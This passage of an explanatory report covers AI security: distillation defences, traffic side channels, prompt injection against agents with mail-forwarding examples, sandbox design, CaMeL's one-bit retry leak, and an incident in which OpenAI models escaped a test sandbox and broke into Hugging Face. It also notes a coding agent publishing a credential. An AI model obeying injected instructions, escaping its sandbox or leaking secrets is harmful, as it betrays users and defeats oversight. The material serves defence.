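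Hiding a model's reasoning affects every customer, including those who do nothing suspicious. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them when they use agents for complex work. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, so a customer who can't see it may intervene too late. A summary preserves some of this warning, but the customer has to trust that it omits nothing important.

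*How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, on the blog of the software company Mozilla.ai, describes a different drawback. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI's API kept hidden reasoning between steps and compacted long conversations. But a developer who relies on that hidden record can't take it to another company's model.

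Anthropic's newest restriction has a similar effect. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit Claude's conversation history on Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, so some developers have had to update their software. Researchers who alter a conversation to see how a model reacts would lose that technique on new accounts.

Developers can also look for groups of accounts that act together. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts because they shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. A request for a careful data analysis looks innocent until hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. This method interferes least with ordinary customers, although the developer has to compare their activity across accounts.

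It can also catch innocent users. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that each common method of extracting reasoning also has harmless uses. A safety researcher who sends a model thousands of similar test questions behaves much like a distiller. Developers could reduce this problem by registering researchers in advance, but that would again favour researchers backed by an institution.

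Anthropic combines all these measures, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent. A distiller would then need 10 to 100 times as much time, or as many accounts, to collect the same amount. The company can count only the extraction it recognises, so the true reduction may be smaller.

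The defences also cost Anthropic money. 许 reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack, and gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Anthropic wants other developers to adopt similar defences because those that do nothing keep such customers, and distillers can move to their less protected models.

### Whether distillation is theft

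In its memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. The case for calling distillation theft is that the distiller uses false accounts to get the benefit of very expensive research, then competes with the company that paid for it. Anthropic says distilled models are also unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. It says the Chinese developer Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading US models, which could then spread without the original restrictions.

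The defense of distillation is that the teacher's developer still has its model and has been paid for each response. Companies in most industries study competitors' products, and the three US agencies themselves called distillation a legitimate technique. AI developers also trained their own models on the work of writers who never gave permission. A developer would struggle to claim copyright in the responses in the United States, where the law requires a human author.

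CNAS defines adversarial distillation as unauthorised extraction that serves a foreign adversary, so the offence depends partly on who benefits. An American company that used the same fake accounts against the same model would fall outside the definition.

Training a student model on another model's ordinary responses is better described as breach of contract than as theft, and also as fraud if the customer lied to get an account. Theft fits better when the student is trained on hidden reasoning, because the original model's developer encrypts that text and never agreed to hand it over, even though it charges for the tokens. The safety argument is the same under either label, because a student model with dangerous abilities and no safeguards is equally dangerous if its developer paid for every response under its own name.

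### What encrypted traffic reveals about conversations

Standard internet encryption hides the words of a response but not the length of each message, because it adds only a fixed number of bytes. Chatbots usually send a few tokens at a time, so an observer, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, can see the length and timing of each piece of text.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each to 28 models 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from message sizes and timing alone, holding back a fifth of the 100 versions for testing.

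Each classifier's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. This score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 100 percent for a perfect classifier and exceeded 98 percent for 17 of the 28 models.

Sensitive topics are rare in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated precision with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. The table shows their results for eight models.

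| Model | Tokens per message | Combined score | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 1 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 98.0% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
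| Google Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1 | 77.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Suppose an observer records a million conversations, of which 100 are about money laundering. Based on the estimates for GPT-4.1 mini, the observer could identify 20 of the 100 with no false alarms. To find 50, the observer would also flag about 430 unrelated conversations.

The perfect scores are less certain than they look. The estimates are consistent with a test on about 2,300 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, so a precision of 100 percent means the classifier raised no false alarms on those 2,300. One false alarm would have lowered the estimated precision at 20 percent recall to under 5 percent. McDonald and Bar Or caution that they are extrapolating and that real traffic may differ from their test. Real traffic is more varied, which would make classification harder, but an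 observer could also collect more training data or watch one person over many conversations.

Providers can disguise the pattern by adding meaningless text of varying length to each message. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this random padding lowered the combined score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. They can also send tokens in batches. In simulations, batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most models, but lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2 to 94.8 percent. Injecting fake messages lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

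A drop of four or five points can matter a lot when the topic is rare. Models that scored between 90 and 94 percent in the original test had an estimated precision of 1.5 percent or less at 20 percent recall, so nearly everyone the observer flagged would not have discussed the topic. McDonald and Bar Or thought padding probably removed the practical risk from current techniques, though better classifiers could bring it back. Sending messages of fixed size at a fixed rate would hide much more, but users would wait longer for text and the provider would pay for extra bandwidth.

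McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced fixes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some other providers declined to make fixes, and several never replied. All the results in the table predate the fixes.

Traffic can reveal more than the topic of a conversation. McDonald and Bar Or cite a 2024 study in which Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct plausible versions of the responses. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to messages. Another study cited by McDonald and Bar Or found that some services answer faster when they have recently processed similar text, which can let one customer learn what another has asked. Padding doesn't address that leak, because the customer measures the delay before the response rather than the size of the response.

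Padding can also weaken an egress limit. It increases the traffic that the limit has to allow, and an intruder who controls the server could replace the random text with encrypted pieces of the weights, which would look just as random. A provider can avoid both problems by adding the padding at a separate gateway, after the limit is applied.

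## Connecting agents to tools and internal services

An agent can leak secrets to anyone it can contact, while a chatbot that only answers questions can leak them only to the person asking. The danger arises when an agent can read private data, takes in text from untrusted sources, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

Suppose an accountant has a mail assistant that can search her mailbox, summarise new messages and send replies. A stranger sends her an email with an instruction for the assistant to forward last month's client invoices to an outside address. This attack is called prompt injection. The model receives the accountant's instructions and the stranger's email as one stretch of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions to follow. If it follows the stranger's, the invoices leave in an ordinary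 email from the accountant's account, so the stranger needs neither her password nor a flaw in the mail software.

Removing any one of the three conditions closes this route. If the assistant can open only the newest message, it can't get to the invoices to forward them. If it can read only what the accountant wrote herself, it never sees the stranger's line. If it can draft messages but not send them, she has to notice the strange address before sending the draft. Each restriction also makes the assistant less useful, since she wants it to look up old invoices, deal with incoming mail and save her time.

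It is also harder than it looks to stop an assistant from sending data out. When an assistant loads a web page or an image, it sends the address to an outside server, and that address can contain private data. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in 2025 and Microsoft fixed, could have let an outsider extract a company's internal data by emailing an employee, even if the employee clicked on nothing.

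### Confining the agent

Developers train models to ignore injected instructions, and they filter or mark outside text before a model reads it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods generally depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee. Operators therefore also limit what an agent can do if an injection succeeds.

A sandbox confines the code that an agent runs. Many sandboxes are containers, which keep programs apart but let them share the host machine's operating system, so a flaw in that system can expose everything else on the machine. A sandbox in its own virtual machine has a separate operating system, and an intruder who takes over that system must still break through the software that simulates the computer. This stronger sandbox uses more memory and takes longer to start. It also doesn't stop an accountant's AI assistant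 from leaking her invoices by email, because the assistant sends mail through a tool she gave it.

An outbound proxy is a server that controls where traffic from the sandbox can go. The operator blocks all direct connections, so traffic must pass through the proxy, which checks each destination against an allow-list. The list is stored outside the sandbox, so an intruder who controls everything inside still can't edit it. Allow-lists work best when the permitted services are read-only. If a permitted site accepts uploads and lets anyone open an account, an attacker can send stolen data to their own account there.

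Agents also need credentials for the services they use. If a key is inside the sandbox, an injected instruction can make the agent read it and send it out. The operator can instead keep the key in the proxy, which adds it to the agent's requests on the way out. An attacker who controls the agent can still misuse the key while the agent is running, so the operator should issue a separate credential for each task and let it expire soon afterwards, like an engineer's four-hour access to the weights.

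An operator can require a person to approve actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as sending an email or paying a bill. The approver should see the real recipient and attachments, because an injected instruction could also distort the agent's description of them. Approvers become less careful as requests multiply. If an agent asks 100 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds to check, the approver has 25 minutes of careful reading to do, and will probably not look closely at the last request after 99 harmless ones. It makes sense to let the agent work freely on drafts and copies, and to require approval only for actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

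### Tracking where data came from

An approver may not know that an attachment contains text from a confidential file, but software can keep track of this. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. A planning model decides what to do but never reads untrusted data, which is handled by a quarantined model that has no tools.

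Suppose the accountant asks her assistant to send Dana, a colleague, a summary of the notes from Monday's meeting. The planning model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but no files or emails. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, looks up Dana's address and sends the summary there.

An interpreter, the software that runs the program, then fetches the notes and labels them with their source and the people allowed to read them. Suppose an outside participant has added an instruction to the notes for the assistant to email the firm's bank details to a stranger. The instruction may distort the summary when the quarantined model reads it, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before the interpreter opened the notes.

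The summary inherits the labels on the notes. The interpreter checks these labels against the operator's policy and sends the summary only if the policy allows Dana to read the notes.

The policy check matters most when a request lets outside text supply a missing detail. If the accountant had asked the assistant to send the summary to everyone listed in the notes, anyone able to edit the notes could have added an address. The program would have followed its planned steps and still sent the summary to the wrong person. A rule about who may receive the data can prevent this even though separating the two models can't.

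CaMeL's tracking has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that a value can depend on a secret and still carry a public label if the secret determines whether the program skips a step, because CaMeL doesn't label what the skipped step would have changed. They also found a leak in the way CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, much as an open or closed file could in Lampson's confinement problem. The loop that starts each new attempt is outside the tracked code, so an attacker could collect one bit per attempt, or a 256-bit key in 256 attempts.

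Delegating work between agents creates further problems. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent retrieved information and passed it to another as part of an instruction. Each agent ran CaMeL, but the second agent's planning model treated the whole instruction as trusted, including text from a database, so a line injected into that text could change that agent's plan. Their modified version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to data as it passes between agents.

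### How much work the tracking prevents

CaMeL makes an agent commit to a plan before it sees the data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but an agent using CaMeL can do so only if the planning model allowed for that. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks in their tests to this restriction.

AssetOpsBench is a benchmark in which a central agent delegates industrial maintenance work to four others. On 112 of its tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest.

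The security tests used a different set of tasks, involving email, banking, Slack and travel, with 949 attack runs per model in each configuration. CaMeL reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 percent, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. Most of the improvement came from two older models. The rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6 to 0.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded only 1.5 percent of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

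As a rough calculation, suppose an operator's agents handle 100,000 tasks and attackers have planted instructions in 100 of them. At the average rates, CaMeL would prevent about 13 successful attacks and cause about 21,600 more tasks to fail, or roughly 1,700 failures for each attack prevented. With the two strongest models, it would cause 13,400 failures and prevent less than one attack.

That comparison probably makes the strongest models look more secure than they are. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect which attacks the benchmark includes, and cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested. If such attackers succeeded 10 percent of the time against the strongest models, CaMeL would prevent ten attacks in the example but cause about 1,340 tasks to fail for each attack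 prevented. That trade-off could be reasonable for an agent that handles medical records, but hardly for one that looks up restaurants.

All these tests ran without policies on where data could go. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with and without such policies on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. They ran each task three times without attacks and then combined it with nine different attacks.

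| System | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, no policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

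The policies stopped the last few attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. The 37.5 percent figure has a margin of error of about 27 points either way because there were so few tasks, and many of CaMeL's attack runs did not finish. Still, Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for TypeGuard, another system that tracks data, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them.

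Few attacks succeeded even without policies because, in about two-thirds of the combinations, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, an instruction to transfer money can't succeed if the user asked only for a summary of recent payments and the program contains no transfer.

Randori recovers much of the lost usefulness while keeping its checks on. It first runs each program on artificial data, so it can correct mistakes before the real run. Its planning model can also endorse a piece of untrusted data, declaring in advance that the program may use it for a sensitive action. Without endorsement, Randori completed 62.5 percent of tasks with Qwen3.7-plus and 54.2 percent with MiMo-v2.5.

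Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A label shows that the payment details came from the file but can't show whether the bill is genuine. Without endorsement, Randori would have refused both the false bill and the real one.

A person could check the bill, and TypeGuard suggests asking the user whenever a policy blocks a task. With policies on, CaMeL completed about 30 fewer of every 100 banking tasks. If asking the user could recover all of them, users would have to answer at least 30 questions per 100 tasks. That is a lot of interruptions, but each would be about a specific movement of data that the policy had flagged.

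### Permissions in the Model Context Protocol

The service that an agent contacts must also control what the agent may do. Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A service offers its tools through an MCP server, and the agent's application connects as a client. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets out how clients get permission under the 28 July 2026 version of the standard. That version was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software.

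Suppose an assistant needs to read a user's calendar. Its first request has no access token, so the calendar's MCP server rejects it with a response that lists the permissions required and the address of the authorization server, which handles logins. The assistant's client opens the authorization server's page in a browser, where the user logs in and approves the permissions. The authorization server returns a temporary code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client attaches this token to every later request, so it never needs the user's password.

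Each token works with only one MCP server. The client has to name that server when it asks for the token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other service and must not pass on the tokens it receives. Otherwise, a malicious calendar service might be able to use the assistant's token to read the user's mail. WorkOS reports that many implementations still don't name the server or check which server a token was issued for, although naming the server has been mandatory since June 2025.

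The protocol advises clients to request only the permissions they need. If the assistant later has to add a meeting, the calendar server refuses the request and names the missing permission. The client then asks for a new token that covers both this permission and the earlier ones, so the assistant keeps the access it still needs. This is called step-up authorization. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, describes it as a way to support long tasks whose needs emerge gradually.

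Permissions can therefore accumulate. An assistant that starts with permission to read a calendar may end up with a token that also lets it change and delete entries. Some clients also receive refresh tokens, which let them renew access without asking the user again. An operator that wants a separate credential for each task has to revoke the access token and any refresh token when each task ends.

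Authorization is optional in MCP, and MCP's authorization procedure applies only to connections over the web. An MCP server that runs as a local program gets its credentials from the computer's settings. If an operator runs that program inside the agent's sandbox, the credentials will be in the sandbox too.

Even a perfect implementation would not protect the accountant's invoices. Her assistant would have valid permission to read and send her mail, and the protocol's authorization rules don't track what passes from one tool to the other.

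### Services inside the boundary

An agent that writes software often needs packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that developers publish online. An operator can cut the agent off from the internet and have an internal service download the packages. But if the agent takes over that service, or gets it to contact another address, the agent gains the service's internet access. If several agents can write to the service, they can also use it to pass data to each other, as with Lampson's storage channels.

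The security company Rapid7 counts package stores, build systems and testing software as part of the security boundary when they sit between a capable agent and the internet. An operator has to examine what each of these services can reach, as well as what the agent can reach directly.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sandbox failed at its only permitted network path, an internal service that stored software packages, according to Borah's *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

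In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a new design that assumes any single part may fail. High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two separate layers of network controls restrict each sandbox, one at the sandbox and one across the surrounding group of machines. Further controls are meant to stop code in the sandbox, or a compromised service, from changing its own network limits. High-risk work has no direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that provides stored copies of web content for specific tasks.

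OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights, and changed its alert and escalation rules. It is also building tools that use its own models to attack these boundaries continuously, because several harmless-looking changes, made days or weeks apart, can combine to open a gap.

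The plan gives no figures for how often the new controls stop a simulated attack, so their benefit is hard to estimate. How much they delayed work is a little clearer. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the new systems. The break-in caused only part of this delay. OpenAI was also preparing for Astra, a model with stronger hacking abilities, and it told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)).

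### An ordinary failure or a new threat

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), the security engineer Marius Horatau regards the incident as a classic failure of segregation. He points out that OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but then gave them a shared service with internet access, which many of them used with the same credentials. Designers of web browsers and other modern sandboxed software assume that an attacker will eventually break out of the sandbox, so they add further barriers to limit the damage.

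Other specialists agreed. Dan Guido, the founder of Trail of Bits, called the incident a failure of containment, and another researcher blamed human error (Сизов, 2026, *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту*). Researchers who studied the attack said it used old techniques that any capable human team would have used, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

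OpenAI argues in its technical report that defenders can no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. Agents can work on many weaknesses at once, share what they find and combine flaws that look minor separately. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI warns that many other models, including open ones, will soon have similar abilities.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI accepts that agents don't change the rules of security and that isolation and least privilege remain vital. Horatau better explains why the boundary failed, since an internet-connected service shared by supposedly isolated programs would be a weakness no matter who attacked it. OpenAI explains why a company can no longer leave such a weakness in place and hope nobody finds it.

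A simple model shows how much sharing between agents matters. Suppose 10,000 agents run one after another, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking any given barrier. With one barrier, the chance that at least one agent escapes is about 63 percent. If there are two independent barriers and an agent must break both by itself, the chance falls to about 0.01 percent. But if a broken barrier stays broken and agents can pass on what they have found, one agent can break the first barrier and a later one the second, which raises the chance to about 26 percent.

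Adding a third barrier would lower that figure only to about 8 percent. Stopping the agents from sharing their discoveries would bring it back to 0.01 percent with only two barriers. Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of the security company LangGuard AI, proposed an arrangement that would help prevent this sharing. He told The Stack, in *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, that agents never needed a package service with internet access. They could instead ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put packages in a read-only location. Agents couldn't leave messages for each other there or use it to reach the internet, but they would have to wait whenever they needed a new package. Whoever handled the requests would also have to check them, since a request for a package is a message that leaves the sandbox.

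## Suppliers, resellers and contractors that handle the data

Many AI products involve resellers, analytics vendors and other kinds of companies that the insurance clerk's assistant did not. Suppose a law firm subscribes to an app that summarises client meetings. The app maker doesn't run a model, so it sends each transcript to a routing service, which offers many companies' models through one API. The routing service forwards the request to an inference host, a company that runs the chosen model on servers rented from a cloud provider. The app maker also pays an analytics vendor to record how people use the app.

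Each company that forwards the transcript decrypts it first, as the insurer's server does. The table shows what each can usually read and what it might store.

| Company | What it can read | What it might keep |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | Transcript, summary and the user's identity | Full history, so that users can reopen old summaries |
| Routing service | Transcript, summary and the app maker's account | Billing records, and the text if someone turns on logging |
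| Inference host | Transcript and summary, but often not the user's name | Samples for testing, security logs |
| Cloud provider | Anything unencrypted on its machines | Disks and backups |
| Analytics vendor | Names, email addresses, clicks | Records of each visit |

If each of the five had an independent 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be nearly 10 percent.

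Analytics vendors hold data worth stealing, even though they normally receive no prompts. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had exported data about its API customers from its analytics vendor, Mixpanel. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts, passwords or keys. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 9 November, but OpenAI could not see exactly what had been taken until Mixpanel shared the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel.

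### Testing promises of zero data retention

Many model hosts promise zero data retention (ZDR), which means they don't routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. OpenRouter, which routes requests to more than 600 models on over 80 hosts, lets customers restrict their requests to hosts that make this promise. But *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026) calls the setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule", because customers can't see what a host stores.

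OpenRouter's settings are also easy to misread. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a news digest by the anoni.net community, turning off training in an account excludes hosts that train on customers' data but not hosts that store it. Excluding those requires a separate setting.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports how the security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts in practice. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent two million prompts containing canaries, which are fake secrets whose use reveals a leak. The canaries included unique web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts that logged every login. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone used it, Dragos knew which prompt had leaked and could look up the model, route and privacy setting it had chosen for that request.

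*OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Dragos found intruders stealing data from three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft began in mid-July. In the largest theft, Dragos sent one host requests containing about 200 keys during a few short periods in late October, and the intruder took every request. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before running a model, so Dragos infers that the intruder was copying requests as they arrived.

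In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts carried the ZDR setting. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. The hosts may have deleted those prompts as promised and still leaked them, because an attacker can copy a request as it arrives, whether or not the host stores it.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace for inference, sellers offered the lowest prices, turned on logging and collected customers' prompts. Several sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and one manually tried passwords found in two prompts. A routing service had been sending some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. It has since told Dragos that it stopped.

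Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. A customer on one of those routes could not have checked every company's privacy policy, because even the researchers couldn't identify all the companies.

### The dispute over MiniMax

One Chinese AI developer's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection". The systems also opened links in prompts sent through American hosts that resold the developer's models, so choosing an American host did not keep the links from the developer.

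Dragos did not name the developer in its study, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, says Dragos identified MiniMax as a company whose systems had exposed data from users who had opted out of retention. OpenRouter had already warned its users by email that third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax's models. It based the warning on test links that someone opened 40 to 130 hours after the request (송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*). A delay that long means someone had stored the links.

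MiniMax replied on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in a log and automatically opened some of them. It confirmed that the affected requests included ZDR requests. MiniMax has turned the system off on the routes it identified and deleted the links. Apart from the opening of the links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

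This explanation accounts for the automatic visits, but the links themselves were sensitive, because anyone who has a private link to a document can often open it without a password. Dragos also found that someone had posted one link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the prompt. Within two minutes, people had opened it on three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and therefore concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But the link could also have come from a log containing only links, so the post proves that someone kept the link, but not that they kept the rest of the prompt.

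As a precaution, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers who had used three of them to treat any confidential information they had sent as exposed and to replace their keys and passwords.

### What planted secrets can't prove

Passing the test is weak evidence that a host deletes its data, because a canary reveals a leak only when someone uses it. A host could keep every prompt for years and still pass, as long as nobody tried the keys or opened the links. A thief who wants a law firm's meeting notes has no reason to try an Amazon key.

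The results also don't show how common leaks are. Dragos has not published the names of the three breached hosts, so customers can't tell from the study whether they used one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos did not count stolen customer prompts, though the hosts processed its bait alongside customers' requests and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves copied those requests too. When a prompt passes through several companies, someone's use of a canary may not reveal which company leaked it. The source of the October theft is clearer because Dragos sent each key to only one host.

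OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that the company had removed three hosts and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. An endpoint is one host's version of one model. OpenRouter did not announce that it had delisted the 125 endpoints, although some press reports said it had. It notified customers who might have been affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. KBY Technologies notes that neither company has said whether the three removed hosts are the three breached ones.

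OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run its own tests continually, and is checking whether hosts forward requests to other companies. An endpoint must pass validation before it regains its ZDR status. The forwarding checks matter most because they can expose an undisclosed company even if it never uses the data it reads.

### Breaches at the hosts

Together AI, an American inference host, leaked prompts that it had stored deliberately. The prompts dated from June and July 2026 (Together AI's *Security event*). According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the company had saved samples of requests to three models, mainly on four days, for software testing. It kept them in a private online repository, but one of its AI coding agents put a credential for the repository into public code. An outsider downloaded the samples, including five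 of the researchers' canaries, and tested secrets found in them (TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*).

Together disclosed the leak on 21 November, more than four months after the last of the four main sampling days. Someone had removed the credential from the public code, but only after the outsider had used it. Deleting the samples after the tests would have reduced the risk more reliably than guarding them.

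NEAR AI, another host, published its *Security Incident Report* (2026) on 9 November, one day after an intruder could have been watching requests on one of its servers. The report attributes the breach to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran NEAR AI's models. From that server the intruder reached other systems and took account details for about 100 users, along with the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys. NEAR AI fixed the flaw, cut off the intruder's access and replaced the affected credentials.

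The intruder could also have read requests in NEAR AI's confidential mode, which uses protected hardware. Attestation didn't prevent this because the flaw was in the approved software. Attestation is still stronger evidence than a written promise because customers can check it.

A breach at one host can affect several products. Fireworks AI disclosed its second security incident in November, which exposed customer data and some chats with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking app (Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*). A Fireworks breach also reached the coding tool Cursor and the taxi company Uber (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*). A problem at a testing contractor can also affect several companies. The contractor Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July about one problem in its tests of their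 models, but the four disclosed it separately over seven weeks (Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

Nanos and colleagues argue that Anthropic's measures against distillation have made inference hosts and smaller cloud companies more attractive targets. Stolen access is useful to anyone who can't open an account. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers have been collecting access tokens to run models at other people's expense.

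### Reducing what suppliers can lose

An operator first needs a list of its suppliers that records the data each receives, the subcontractors it uses and the credentials it holds. Without such a list, the law firm's app maker couldn't tell its clients whether a breach at a particular host affected them. A list based on contracts would still have missed the undisclosed companies that Dragos found, so the operator should also test where requests go and compare the results with the list.

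Rašić advises OpenRouter customers to vet particular hosts and send requests only to those. This makes the inventory shorter and more accurate, but the app may stop working when a chosen host is unavailable, and a host could still forward requests elsewhere. Dragos recommends sending requests directly to the company that runs the model, which removes the routing service but not the host.

Contracts can require each supplier to impose the same rules on its subcontractors, report breaches by a deadline and accept inspections, but a small app maker has little power to demand such terms from a large host. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says customers often lack the bargaining power and technical visibility to enforce standards further up the supply chain, and suppliers can reasonably reply that they are only one link in it. Trust is then "frequently assumed rather than verified". Even if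 a contract brings compensation after a leak, the client's secrets are no longer confidential.

Sending less data limits what a supplier can leak, whether or not it is honest. The app maker could replace clients' names with codes before sending a transcript, then put the names back in the summary, so that only its own servers hold the list matching codes to names. It should also remove passwords, keys and private links. However, a description of a dispute may identify the client even without a name, and a model can't summarise facts it doesn't receive.

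Giving each supplier its own key limits the damage when one leaks. If the app maker uses a single key everywhere, a breach forces it to replace the key in every system at once, and it can't tell from the key which supplier leaked it. With separate keys, it can cancel the leaked one and keep the rest working. A spending limit on each key also caps the charges a thief can run up.

The app maker can plant canaries of its own, as Dragos recommends. Suppose a thief copies a tenth of the app maker's prompts and tries half the keys in them. The thief has a 5 percent chance of trying any given canary, so the app maker would need to plant 59 for a 95 percent chance of catching the theft. A company that sends thousands of prompts a day can easily plant that many, but a law firm that sends ten a day may not notice a leak for months.

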